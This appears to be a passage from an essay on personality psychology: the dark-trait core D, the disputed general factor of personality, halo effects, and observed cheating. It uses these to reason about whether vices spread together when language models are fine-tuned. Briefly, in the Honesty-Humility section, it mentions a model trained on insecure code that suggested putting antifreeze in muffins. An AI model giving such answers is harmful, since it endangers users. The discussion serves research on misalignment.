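Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler first fitted the bifactor model to 93 items from questionnaires on nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. The results supported a single general factor, D. After accounting for D, they found that the specific traits rarely improved predictions of other outcomes, least of all behavior. D also hardly changed when they estimated it from random subsets of the items. They compare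 D to the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists can measure with many different sets of puzzles.

The German data also bear on whether vices change together within a person, which is closer to what happens when a model is fine-tuned. The same group reports that changes in people's dark traits over the four years could be traced to changes in D. But the researchers observed these changes and did not cause them, so a bitter divorce, or just a more candid mood in the second round, could have shifted all of a person's answers at once. Only 470 of the original 1,261 participants completed both rounds, and they may not be typical.

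### Measuring D

The 93 items were not ideal for measuring D, since about a quarter had low loadings on it and only 10 were reverse-keyed (agreeing with them counts against the trait). In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) set out to build a better questionnaire, using seven samples totaling more than 165,000 people. Most participants came from a website that gave visitors their D score. The group had set it up after media around the world covered the theory.

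The group began with 184 items from questionnaires on 12 dark traits and reworded about a third of them, so that roughly half the items would be reverse-keyed. They then removed weak and repetitive items in stages. In a sample of 74,477 people, the strongest factor accounted for 27% of the variation in answers to the 162 items then in use, while each of the next 13 accounted for 1% to 3%. The group made the final choice partly with an algorithm modeled on natural selection, which repeatedly combined and altered sets of items and kept those that scored best on several criteria, including high loadings on D and a good fit to a single factor.

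This produced a questionnaire of 70 items and shorter versions of 35 and 16. All three were highly reliable. Internal consistency, which indicates how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another, was 0.97 for the longest version and 0.91 for the shortest, where 1 is perfect. When 77 people retook the questionnaire about five weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.95 for the longest version and 0.90 for the shortest.

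In the 70-item version, D accounted for 85% of the common variance. Egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, entitlement, psychopathy and spitefulness had so little variance left over that the researchers dropped their specific factors from the model. These results are limited evidence for a single core because the researchers had chosen the items partly for how well they fitted one. For example, they had removed several psychopathy items about recklessness because these were only weakly related to the total score. Moshagen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using their items to measure the individual traits. The earlier figure of 27%, calculated before most of the item selection, is better evidence of how dominant the general factor is.

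### What people high in D do

A questionnaire can show that people who say one bad thing about themselves also say others. To test whether D also predicts behavior, Moshagen and colleagues gave 498 participants a chance to cheat in a second session, ten days after they filled in the D questionnaire. At the end of the session, participants faced three dull tasks, such as counting how often the letter "y" appeared in a list of 100 made-up words. They could skip the tasks if they tossed a coin twice and reported two heads. Nobody checked the coin, and everyone received full pay either way, so the only reward for lying was avoiding the tasks.

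An honest person gets two heads a quarter of the time, so the researchers could not tell which individuals had cheated, but they could estimate what share had. If 40% of a group reports two heads, for example, the share of cheaters *c* satisfies *c* + 0.25(1 − *c*) = 0.40, which gives *c* = 0.20. A similar correction gave an estimated correlation of 0.34 between D and cheating.

Another 537 people divided money between themselves and a stranger. In six choices that measured how much they cared about the stranger's payoff, people high in D were less generous (r = −0.43). Nine other choices tested for sadism by letting participants give up some of their own money to make the stranger lose even more. The correlation between D and sadistic choices was 0.22.

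These are respectable figures for a personality questionnaire, since a single decision depends on many things besides character. But they are well below the correlations between D and other questionnaires, which were about 0.66 for aggression and 0.92 for seeing the world as a ruthless competitive jungle. A correlation of 0.92 is about what you would expect from two versions of the same test. So vices may look more closely connected in people's descriptions of themselves than in their conduct. Psychologists outside the D program have also studied whether moral behaviors go together when researchers observe them directly.

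### Is D just low Honesty-Humility?

Some psychologists think D adds little to an existing personality dimension. The HEXACO model of personality has six broad dimensions, one more than the Big Five, and the extra one is Honesty-Humility. People low in it flatter others to get favors, will cheat or steal for gain, enjoy displaying wealth and feel entitled to special treatment. In 2018, Hodson and colleagues reported that low Honesty-Humility shared up to 90% of its variance with the common core of the dark triad, and concluded that the two were almost the same.

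Horsten and colleagues disagreed. Their group includes all three of the psychologists who proposed D. Across four studies with more than 2,500 people, D and low Honesty-Humility shared about 66% of their variance. Horsten and colleagues attribute the difference from the 90% figure to the wider range of traits that D covers. They also looked for outcomes that one predicts better than the other:

| Trait or behavior | Correlation with D | Correlation with low Honesty-Humility |
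|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Psychopathy, four years later | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spitefulness, four years later | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Distrust | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Desire for social recognition | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Grandiose narcissism, four years later | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sadistic choices with real money | 0.13 | 0.19 |

D was more closely related to callousness, spite and distrust, while low Honesty-Humility was more closely related to vanity. Horsten and colleagues had expected D to predict sadistic choices better than low Honesty-Humility, because greedy people should not want to pay to hurt a stranger. But the two correlations did not differ reliably, and together the two dimensions explained only 4% of the variation in those choices. Horsten and colleagues suggest that participants got little satisfaction from harming someone whose reaction they could not see.

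The differences in the table are real, but the content of the measures makes them less surprising. D questionnaires include items about indifference to other people's suffering, so they should predict callousness, while the HEXACO model puts empathy under Emotionality, a separate dimension. The evidence shows that the two measures are not interchangeable. It does not settle which of them, if either, measures the common core of vice, because that depends partly on which traits researchers call dark.

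Whether the core of dark traits is low Honesty-Humility or D affects which vices should spread together in a language model. Training a model to deceive should make it greedier and more boastful in either case, but cruelty should rise more if the core is D. A model trained on insecure code suggested putting antifreeze in muffins, which fits D somewhat better, though a single answer is very weak evidence.

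### Other explanations for a general factor

Some of the correlation among dark traits could come from the questionnaires, because researchers sometimes use the same or almost the same statement to measure different traits. O'Boyle and colleagues quote an item about how hard it is to get ahead without cutting corners to illustrate Machiavellianism, and Horsten and colleagues quote the same item to illustrate egoism. Anyone who agrees with it scores higher on both traits, whether or not the traits are otherwise related. Moshagen and colleagues removed 19 items from their pool because they were too similar to others.

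Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose this habit accounts for 10% of the variation in every answer. It then adds 0.10 to the correlation between two items keyed in the same direction, and subtracts 0.10 when one of them is reverse-keyed. Because only 10 of the 93 items are reverse-keyed, about 81% of pairs are keyed in the same direction, and the average correlation rises by about 0.06. In the 70-item questionnaire, half the items are reverse-keyed, so the effect almost cancels out. A strong general factor appeared there too, so the habit of agreeing cannot be its main explanation.

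Reverse-keyed items do not correct for people's desire to look good. Someone who wants to look good will disagree that hurting people is exciting and agree that they feel sorry when they upset someone, and both answers lower their D score. A more candid person with the same character would score higher on every trait. If people differ in how much they care about looking good, their answers will contain a general factor even if their actual vices are unrelated. The same problem is central to the dispute over a general factor of personality. Reports from friends or colleagues would help, and *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* recommends them, but Moshagen and colleagues relied on self-reports for every measurement of D. The coin-toss result suggests that D scores reflect more than candor, since it is hard to see why people who are merely more honest about their faults would cheat more.

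Even if people answered honestly and accurately, their answers could produce a general factor without a single cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about intelligence in 1916. Suppose that 100 unrelated influences affect how people treat one another, such as a short temper, a strict father or a grudge against the rich, and that each questionnaire item depends on a random 30 of them. Two items will share 9 influences on average. If all the influences are equally strong, the items will correlate at about 9/30, or 0.3. The items in the 70-item questionnaire had an average loading of 0.56 on D, which implies a typical correlation of 0.56², or about 0.31. A hundred separate causes could therefore produce correlations as strong as the observed ones, and a one-factor model would fit them well.

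Human text could explain correlated misbehavior in language models even if D is not a single cause in people. If people's vices are correlated for many different reasons and writers record those correlations, a language model could still represent much of the pattern with one direction, and would then have a general factor of badness that people lack.

### The light triad

D questionnaires treat virtue as the reverse of vice, since agreeing with a kind statement lowers the score just as disagreeing with a cruel one does. In 2019, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues measured virtue separately, as a "light triad" of Kantianism (treating people as ends in themselves and not merely as means), humanism (valuing the dignity of each individual) and faith in humanity (believing that people are basically good). They found only a moderate negative correlation between light and dark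 scores. If virtue were simply the absence of vice, the correlation would be close to −1, apart from measurement error.

With a moderate negative correlation, many people can still have a mix of dark and light traits. If the correlation is −0.5, for example, about 12% of people who score two standard deviations above average on the dark triad would still score above average on the light triad. Someone might manipulate colleagues and still sincerely believe that most people are good, and many people who would never hurt anyone have little faith in humanity.

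Some virtues are also closer to being the opposite of vice than others. In one of Horsten and colleagues' studies, D correlated at −0.76 with empathic concern, so people high in D reported much less sympathy for others. Moshagen and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.35 with a different empathy questionnaire. If language models have learned the same structure, training one to be cruel should greatly reduce its sympathy but have less effect on what it says about human nature. Training a model to speak well of humanity might do little to stop it from lying.

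## The dispute over a general factor of personality

Some psychologists argue that desirable traits of every kind tend to occur together. People who are kinder than average, for example, would also tend to be calmer, more organized, more outgoing and more curious. These psychologists call the dimension behind this pattern the general factor of personality. Critics reply that the pattern comes mostly from how people rate themselves and one another. Even if the critics are right, the pattern could matter for language models, because people who rate others as all good or all bad may also write about them that way.

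### From five traits to one

The Big Five traits are independent in theory, but people's scores on them correlate. In 1997 the psychologist John Digman found that the traits form two groups. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious and low in neuroticism, and psychologists now call the factor behind these three traits Stability. Extraversion and openness share another factor, Plasticity. Because Stability and Plasticity also correlate, researchers can place a single factor above both.

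A simpler method skips the middle level. Researchers reverse the neuroticism scores, so that a high score is desirable on every trait, and then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person. If every pair of traits correlates at *r*, this component accounts for (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the total variation. That is 50% at *r* = 0.375 and still 20% at *r* = 0, so the baseline for a reported percentage is 20%.

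The Slovenian psychologist Janek Musek introduced the general factor in 2007. Musek (2024) recalls finding a very strong first factor in three samples with three different questionnaires. He named it the Big One. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that Musek suggested it has a physiological basis in the brain's serotonin and dopamine systems.

J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing soon found a general factor in several older datasets, including Digman's. The largest study in this line, which they published with two colleagues in 2010, used questionnaires from 628,640 website visitors. Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker combined 212 sets of correlations among the Big Five, from 144,117 people, in *The General Factor of Personality* (2010). According to *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, they used every set that peer-reviewed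 international journals published between 2000 and 2008, and corrected the correlations for measurement error. The result supported Stability, Plasticity and a general factor above them.

### How much the factor explains

Hardly anyone disputes the correlations, but Revelle and Wilt (2010) argued in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* that Musek, Rushton and others had measured the general factor in ways that exaggerate it.

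The first principal component can be large even when there is no general factor. If six questions all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first component accounts for 42% of the variation. It also accounts for 42% in a second set of six questions that form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and 0 between the groups. Revelle and Wilt prefer a statistic called omega hierarchical, which is the share of variation in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. It is 0.72 for the first set and 0 for the second.

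They calculated both statistics for datasets that supporters of the factor had used, and for some classic sets of mental ability tests:

| Data | First component's share of variation | General factor's share of variation in an average scale or test | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musek, Big Five Inventory | 50% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Musek, International Personality Item Pool | 42% | 17% | 0.40 |
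| Musek, Big Five Observer | 45% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Digman's data | 40% | 14% | 0.35 |
| Average of eight personality datasets | 42% | 16% | 0.38 |
| Average of five ability datasets | 44% | 33% | 0.73 |

Personality looks almost as unified as ability when judged by the first component, but the general factor of personality is only about half as strong as general intelligence on the other two measures.

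In data on 6,412 people, Rushton and Irwing reported that the general factor explained 54% of the variation in Stability and Plasticity. It explained only 16% of the variation in the Big Five scores, because Stability and Plasticity themselves explain only part of that variation. In the website study, the two figures were 57% and 15%. Also, when a general factor is placed above only two others, its loadings cannot be determined from the data. If Stability and Plasticity correlate at 0.36, for example, loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 fit as well as loadings of 0.9 and 0.4.

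Revelle and Wilt also showed that choosing which end of a scale to call high can create a general factor. They simulated 24 items spread evenly around a circle, with two unrelated dimensions and no general factor. Reversing the scoring of 12 items raised omega hierarchical from 0 to 0.72. Ability tests avoid this problem because a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, whereas researchers can equally well score the same personality scale as neuroticism or as emotional stability.

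This criticism seems less damaging for the Big Five than for a long list of items. Researchers use each trait's meaning to decide which end is desirable and score it in that direction, and the correlations are then usually positive. Five traits form ten pairs, so if the signs were random, all ten would be positive only about once in 1,024 tries. So something connects the traits with desirability, even if the connection is weak.

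The general factor may not be the same in every sample. Revelle and Wilt compared the general factors from five Big Five datasets using a similarity measure on which a good match should exceed 0.95, and only three of the ten comparisons did. Their answer to whether there is a general factor of personality was "Not one that is worth talking about." In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2024), Revelle still warns against treating such factors as real things without checking whether they are useful.

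### Social effectiveness

Supporters of the factor think it reflects how well people handle social life. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, suggest that it is much the same as emotional intelligence, meaning knowledge of emotions and social situations along with the ability and motivation to use it. Two people might be equally prone to anxiety, but the one with more emotional intelligence would manage it better and so get a lower neuroticism score. It would also help them restrain their temper, keep promises and get on with strangers. Scores on several traits would then vary together, even though people would still differ in many other ways. Van der Linden and colleagues say the factor usually accounts for 20% to 60% of the variation in traits.

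Their main evidence is that the factor predicts things outside the questionnaire. The 2010 study linked it to supervisors' ratings of job performance, and other studies have found links to leadership, social status and objectively measured delinquency. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, men who scored higher on the factor had more children. These relationships would be hard to explain if the factor were only a bias in how people answer questions.

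They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Pelt and colleagues, in which extraversion correlated at 0.15 with job performance, but at −0.01 once the researchers removed the general factor. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that extraverts do better at work mainly because of the general factor. But removing the factor also removes whatever extraversion shares with conscientiousness, which could help people at work on its own. One would expect this result if the general factor were real, but it could also arise without a single cause.

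The link with emotional intelligence has a similar weakness. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, by van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, combined 142 data sources on 36,268 people, but many tests of emotional intelligence ask people to describe themselves. Anyone who gives flattering answers to a personality questionnaire will probably do the same on those tests. The delinquency findings are more persuasive because they don't depend on people's opinions of themselves.

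These findings could hold even if the factor is mostly bias. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on the factor reflects a real quality, and that quality correlates at 0.4 with job performance. The scores would still correlate with performance at 0.2, because the correlation is multiplied by the square root of a quarter, which is one half.

### Flattering items and blended traits

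Many personality items are in effect questions about whether someone is a good person. People who want to look good are likely to agree with "I get along well with others", while "I usually go along with what others want" describes similar behavior less flatteringly. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson (2009) found that a single factor related to social desirability accounted for almost everything the Big Five had in common in three questionnaires. They then reworded items to make them more neutral. The five traits still emerged, and people who cared little about looking good answered the two versions in much the same way.

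In a later project report, Bäckström describes the reverse experiment, in which making items more evaluative increased the general factor. This is good evidence that wording affects the factor's size, because the researchers changed the wording themselves. The bias may involve seeming capable as well as nice. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* (2020) found that items about how competently people do things create a factor above the Big Five.

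Van der Linden and colleagues reply that neutral wording shrinks the factor without eliminating it, and that people do tend to behave in socially desirable ways. Wording that removes all desirability from an item may therefore also remove part of the trait. This objection is fair, but if rewording an item about sociability changes how strongly sociability correlates with tidiness, the original wording probably contributed to the correlation. *Is there a genetic correlation between general factors of intelligence and personality* cites one study against this explanation, in which statistically removing self-esteem or social desirability did not greatly reduce the factor.

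In 2009 Michael Ashton and colleagues offered an explanation that does not depend on people rating themselves too favorably. They argued that the Big Five correlate because some narrower traits, called facets, belong to more than one of the five. Warmth, for instance, belongs partly to extraversion and partly to agreeableness. Suppose extraversion and agreeableness are unrelated, but the questionnaire scale for each also measures the other, with 15% of the weight given to its own trait. The two scales will then correlate at 0.3/1.0225, or about 0.29, even without a general factor.

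Van der Linden and colleagues object that Ashton's account doesn't explain why the facets themselves correlate. They add that controlling for correlations among individual items would probably make the Big Five disappear too. Ashton's account also requires most blends to combine desirable traits with other desirable traits. But assertive people are outgoing and often not very agreeable, so assertiveness should weaken the general factor.

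### Several raters for the same person

Researchers can use ratings by friends and colleagues to separate real traits from bias. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the evaluative halo, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences their ratings of that person's separate traits. If Maria likes Tom, she may rate him as kinder, cleverer and more reliable than he is. Her rating of his kindness will then agree with her rating of his reliability, but not necessarily with another colleague's rating of his reliability.

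Suppose kindness and reliability correlate at 0.30 when the same person rates both, but only at 0.05 when different people rate them. Raters judge traits imperfectly, so some of that drop is due to error. If two people's ratings of the same trait correlate at 0.5, dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives a corrected correlation of 0.10. Two thirds of the original 0.30 would then come from the individual rater.

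*The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) reports four analyses of this type, using a model that included halo as well as Stability and Plasticity. Different raters agreed moderately about a person's Stability and Plasticity, but halo was mostly unique to each rater. *Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2014) likewise found an evaluative factor in both self-ratings and peer ratings, but the two factors did not correlate. In a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, *When personality psychologists are high*, Schimmack also credits a 2006 study by Colin DeYoung with strong evidence that evaluative bias contributes to the correlations.

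Van der Linden and colleagues think some of this research removes the general factor by mistake. Controlling first for what raters agree on about each separate trait also removes the part of the general factor that those traits contain. They say studies find substantial agreement when they directly compare people's general factor scores with the scores their acquaintances give them.

But direct comparison can mislead in the other direction, because a general factor score combines five trait scores. Suppose the five traits are unrelated, two raters' scores for each trait correlate at 0.5, and halo makes each rater's own scores correlate at 0.3. The raters' total scores will still correlate at 2.5/11, or about 0.23, because they agree on the separate traits. Agreement on the total is therefore weak evidence for a general factor. The correlation between one rater's score for kindness and another's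 for reliability is more informative, and the analyses that use such correlations mostly favor halo. I think there is most likely a small real factor and a larger halo effect, though the delinquency findings make the real factor hard to dismiss.

### Halo in writing

If most of the general factor is halo, it is poor evidence about whether kind people are reliable, but a language model could still learn it. Psychologists discount halo because raters disagree about who deserves the good ratings, but a model predicts text one document at a time, and a document usually has one writer. An admirer's biography of a politician may describe someone honest, brave and charming, and an enemy's may describe someone dishonest, cowardly and dull. Together the books are poor evidence of the politician's character, but each is consistent, so a model that has read half of either can use its tone to predict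 the rest. For kindness and reliability, the model would learn something closer to the correlation of 0.30 within one rater than the 0.05 between raters.

This argument holds only if halo affects what people write, not just how they fill in rating scales. Someone filling in a questionnaire has to judge a colleague's tidiness even if they have never thought about it, but someone writing about that colleague can leave it out. Not every questionnaire artifact would carry over to text. A factor that came from reversed scoring would have no counterpart there, because text has no scoring key to reverse. Blended traits would carry over, since "warm" suggests both friendliness and kindness wherever it appears.

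Most of the evidence for the general factor also comes from people rating themselves, while much of what a model reads describes someone else, including politicians, criminals and celebrities whom most writers have never met. That difference may make the factor stronger in text. According to *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality*, people rely more on implicit personality theories, their shared beliefs about which traits go together, when they rate people they don't know well. The paper therefore predicted that traits would correlate more strongly in ratings of others than in self-ratings, and data from earlier research showed a clear difference between self-ratings and peer ratings.

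Ratings of whole social groups show an even stronger halo. In three samples from *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, omega hierarchical was 0.75, 0.87 and 0.77 for an overall evaluation, but only 0.38, 0.06 and 0.00 for the part specific to morality. Competence was more independent in one sample, at 0.66. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.38 for personality questionnaires, because the items and the number of scales differ. They still suggest that a general good–bad judgment can dominate when people describe others from a distance.

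Even if halo is common in text, it would still have to affect how a model answers users, not only how it describes people.

### A wider cluster than vice

The D factor comes from questionnaires about harming and exploiting people. A general factor of desirability covers much more, including calmness, which most people want but can lack without being wicked. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* reported a correlation of −0.86 between the general factor and neuroticism, and suggested that the factor might be little more than the absence of neurotic tendencies.

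If a language model has learned this wider pattern, training it to be unkind should affect traits that have nothing to do with morality. *Beyond metacognition*, which used a Chinese version of a Big Five questionnaire, provides loadings that make the prediction concrete. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's agreeableness by 2 standard deviations and the other traits change as an observer would infer:

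| Trait | Loading on the general factor | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.55 | −2 (the trained change) |
| Neuroticism | −0.67 | +0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.70 |
| Extraversion | 0.56 | −0.62 |
| Openness | 0.11 | −0.12 |

The model would become more anxious, careless and withdrawn as well as nastier, but its curiosity would hardly change. Openness's small loading on the general factor may be common among younger people or particular to certain samples. In *General Factor of Personality and Its Relationship with the Dark Triad*, a study of Slovenian adolescents, openness did not correlate significantly with any of the other four traits.

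Research on dark traits suggests that people who score high on them are disagreeable but not necessarily anxious. A model that had learned this pattern would become crueler and more manipulative but could stay calm. Researchers could tell whether a model had learned this pattern or a general factor by fine-tuning it on cruel replies and then checking whether it also expresses more worry, makes more careless mistakes and avoids conversation, as a general factor would predict. They would need to test its behavior, because models' questionnaire answers have their own biases.

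## Do moral behaviors go together when they are observed?

People who fill in questionnaires may flatter themselves, and people who rate a friend may let their overall impression influence every answer. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving people a chance to lie, steal or share, and recording what they do. These studies find that people who commit one bad act are more likely to commit others. But a single act predicts another poorly, especially when the two are of different kinds.

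### Cheating in the classroom

The largest early study was the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested about 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly aged 8 to 16, and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. The first, *Studies in Deceit*, describes dozens of situations in which a child could cheat, lie or steal without apparent risk.

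In one, children took a school test. The researchers secretly copied their answers so they could detect changes, then returned the papers with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is nearly impossible without peeking, so a high score suggested cheating. Other tests gave children the chance to keep working after the signal to stop, misreport their own results in athletic contests, or pocket coins from puzzle boxes.

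Children who copied from the key on one test tended to copy on another, with a correlation of about 0.70. Copying correlated at only about 0.29 with adding answers to a timed test after the signal to stop. Tests given in the classroom correlated with one another at about 0.26 on average, and with tests given outside it at about 0.17. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn particular habits in particular situations, that honesty is not a single inner trait, and that few children are consistently honest or dishonest.

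In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed their data, keeping the more reliable tests and looking for a common factor. The first principal component accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation. Burton saw this as evidence of a modest general tendency toward honesty, but agreed that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest.

Burton's figures don't imply stronger correlations than the original figures do. If the six tests were unrelated, the first component would still account for 17% of the variation, and an average correlation of 0.25 would raise that to 37.5%. A first component of this size can also arise without a general factor, as Revelle and Wilt showed for personality questionnaires. So the disagreement was mainly about whether correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 are enough to call honesty a trait.

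Burton also suggested two reasons why honesty might spread from one situation to another. The first is that some situations look alike, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. The second depends on language. Children learn to call different acts by the same name, and a child who has learned that copying and peeking are both "cheating" has a reason to treat them the same way.

### Adding up many acts

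Whether a child cheats on a given afternoon depends on character, but also on how hard the test is, who is watching and whether the child slept. When researchers average many acts, the influences other than character tend to cancel out. The psychologist Seymour Epstein made this the standard defense of traits in 1979, using people's daily records of their feelings and behavior.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, found the same pattern. For six weeks, 42 students recorded how they felt whenever a watch went off, at two random times a day. Single reports were seldom consistent from one situation to another, but a student's average mood was very stable, with correlations across three weeks of 0.79 for positive feelings and 0.81 for negative ones. Because the students reported feelings, the study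 is a good illustration of the arithmetic of averaging but weaker evidence about morality.

The arithmetic goes back to 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula. Suppose each act has a variance of 1 and any two acts correlate at *r*. The average of *k* acts then has a variance of [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*, and its covariance with the average of another *k* acts is *r*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the correlation between the two averages, which is the reliability of either one:

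*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For 20 acts that correlate at 0.2, *R* is 4/4.8, or 0.83. That is as reliable as many published questionnaires, although each act on its own is a weak measure. The same assumptions show how well an average predicts one further act:

| Number of acts averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
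| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The values in the right-hand column cannot exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. Someone who has watched a child 100 times can describe the child's usual conduct very accurately and still often be wrong about what the child will do tomorrow.

Hartshorne and May also gave children five tests of helpfulness, and their own results show the benefit of averaging. The tests correlated with one another at only about 0.20, but in 1983 Rushton and two colleagues pointed out that the combined score correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. Halo cannot easily explain a correlation this high, because it affects the reputations but not the tests.

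Averaging strengthens the case for a general trait only if the acts come from a wide range of situations. Averaging twenty occasions of copying from an answer key would measure that behavior very well, but it wouldn't show whether people who copy are also dishonest in other situations.

### Modern cheating tasks

Today researchers usually measure dishonesty much as Moshagen and colleagues did, with a private coin toss or die roll, though the reward for reporting a win is usually money.

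Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, pooled 16 such studies with 5,002 responses and estimated that about 26% of people were willing to lie. The best predictor was Honesty-Humility, the sixth dimension of the HEXACO model. An estimated 38.1% of people one standard deviation below the average on it would cheat, compared with 14.8% of people one standard deviation above. The odds of cheating roughly halve with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility (odds ratio 0.53), which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33 in magnitude with an underlying tendency to cheat.

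The relationship was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the chance to cheat. This suggests that people were not simply acting in line with answers they had just given.

These studies compare questionnaire answers with a single act. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) compares acts with one another. The researchers gave 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. They varied the task, the size of the reward and whether cheating earned money or got people out of tedious work. In most cases, they found strong consistency in people's cheating.

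This seems to contradict Hartshorne and May, but there are two ways to reconcile the results. One is that the modern tasks all had the same structure: participants could profit from a lie that nobody could detect. The Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* reports Thielmann's view that earlier researchers found little consistency because they compared very different situations. The correlation of 0.70 between two tests with answer keys fits that view well.

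Luck also hides consistency in raw reports. Suppose 26% of people always report winning a coin toss, whatever the result, and everyone else reports honestly. On each toss, 63% of people will report a win, but reports on two tosses will correlate at only 0.21, because about half of the honest people will win one toss and lose the other. Thielmann and colleagues developed a statistical model to estimate consistency in tasks like this.

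Researchers can avoid the problem of luck by comparing what people claim with what they actually did. In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) had 63 people report their own results on a spot-the-difference task, a throwing task and a strength test. People who exaggerated in one task tended to exaggerate in the others, though the sample is very small. Those who scored higher on a measure of social desirability also exaggerated more. If that is typical, people who want to look good underreport their vices on questionnaires but cheat more, which would make the link between questionnaires and behavior look weaker than it is.

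The link between how likely people say they are to break the law and whether they cheat when given the chance can be very weak. In *What Deters Crime?*, people from five countries said how likely they were to commit seven illegal acts and then had a chance to cheat at dice for money. The correlation between the two was 0.08 overall. It was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, mainly because of the students in those samples, and was not significant in China, Colombia or Portugal.

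### From cheating to other vices

A tendency to cheat in several settings is still a single vice. The explanation from human text depends on different vices going together, and there is less behavioral evidence for that.

Heck and colleagues found that three parts of Honesty-Humility predicted honest behavior about equally well, with odds ratios of 0.63 for fairness, 0.64 for modesty, and 0.67 for indifference to luxury and status. Fairness covers fraud and theft, and a few of its items ask directly about theft, so we would expect it to predict cheating. The other two parts are less obviously related. Each part had only two or three items, so the differences among them mean little, but people who describe themselves as vain or greedy do seem more likely to cheat when they get the chance.

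Other undesirable traits mattered much less. Extraversion showed no clear relationship with cheating, and conscientiousness showed a weak one that disappeared once Honesty-Humility was in the model. The result for neuroticism was inconclusive. These findings fit a narrower moral cluster better than a general factor of personality, which would make cheaters noticeably more withdrawn, disorganized and anxious as well. A 2024 follow-up by three of the same researchers, summarized in the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), found that dark traits predict dishonesty almost entirely through D, the core they share.

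A 2014 study by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand extends the evidence to generosity. More than 1,400 people played economic games with real money. In a public goods game, for example, each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters enlarge and divide equally. The group does best if everyone gives, even though each player does best by keeping their money. People who gave more in one game gave more in others. Decisions made about four months apart correlated as strongly as decisions made at the same time. Peysakhovich and colleagues called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype".

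However, cooperative people were not more willing to pay to punish others for breaking norms, and they were not less competitive. Many people would call cooperation, punishing norm-breakers and not being competitive virtues, or at least connect them, so a theory that all good behaviors rise together would have been wrong here.

Records of real misconduct can show links between vices that researchers could not provoke in a laboratory. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana reported in 2019 that police officers and financial advisers who used a website for extramarital affairs were more likely to have committed professional misconduct. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief used the site were more than twice as likely to have engaged in corporate misconduct. The explanation requires correlations like these, between acts as different as cheating on a spouse and cheating investors.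 However, the correlations could partly reflect a taste for risk rather than dishonesty.

### Delinquency and self-control

Researchers who study delinquency have found broader clusters. In the 1970s, Richard and Shirley Jessor argued that heavy drinking, marijuana use, delinquency and early sex form a single syndrome in American adolescents, and in 1985 John Donovan and Richard Jessor found that one factor could account for the correlations among them. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi proposed low self-control as a cause. They argued that people with little self-control take whatever is immediately attractive, which makes them more prone to crime, smoking and accidents. A 2000 meta-analysis by Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen found that low self-control predicted crime with an average effect above 0.20.

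In 2002, Robert Krueger and colleagues tested 1,048 seventeen-year-old twins for a general factor linking alcohol dependence, drug dependence, antisocial behavior in adolescence, childhood conduct disorder (a persistent pattern of acts such as fighting, lying and stealing) and an unrestrained personality. One factor, which they called externalizing, linked all five. By comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half, they estimated that 81% of the variation in this factor was genetic. Each of the five also had causes of its own, many of them environmental.

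These are good reasons to think that bad conduct clusters in people, but most of the data come from interviews and questionnaires about past acts, so differences in candor could inflate the correlations. The cluster also seems to reflect mainly poor impulse control. A teenager who drinks, steals and crashes a car is not much like an assistant that politely hands over code with a hidden security hole, because the assistant's act requires no loss of self-control.

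### The situationist reading

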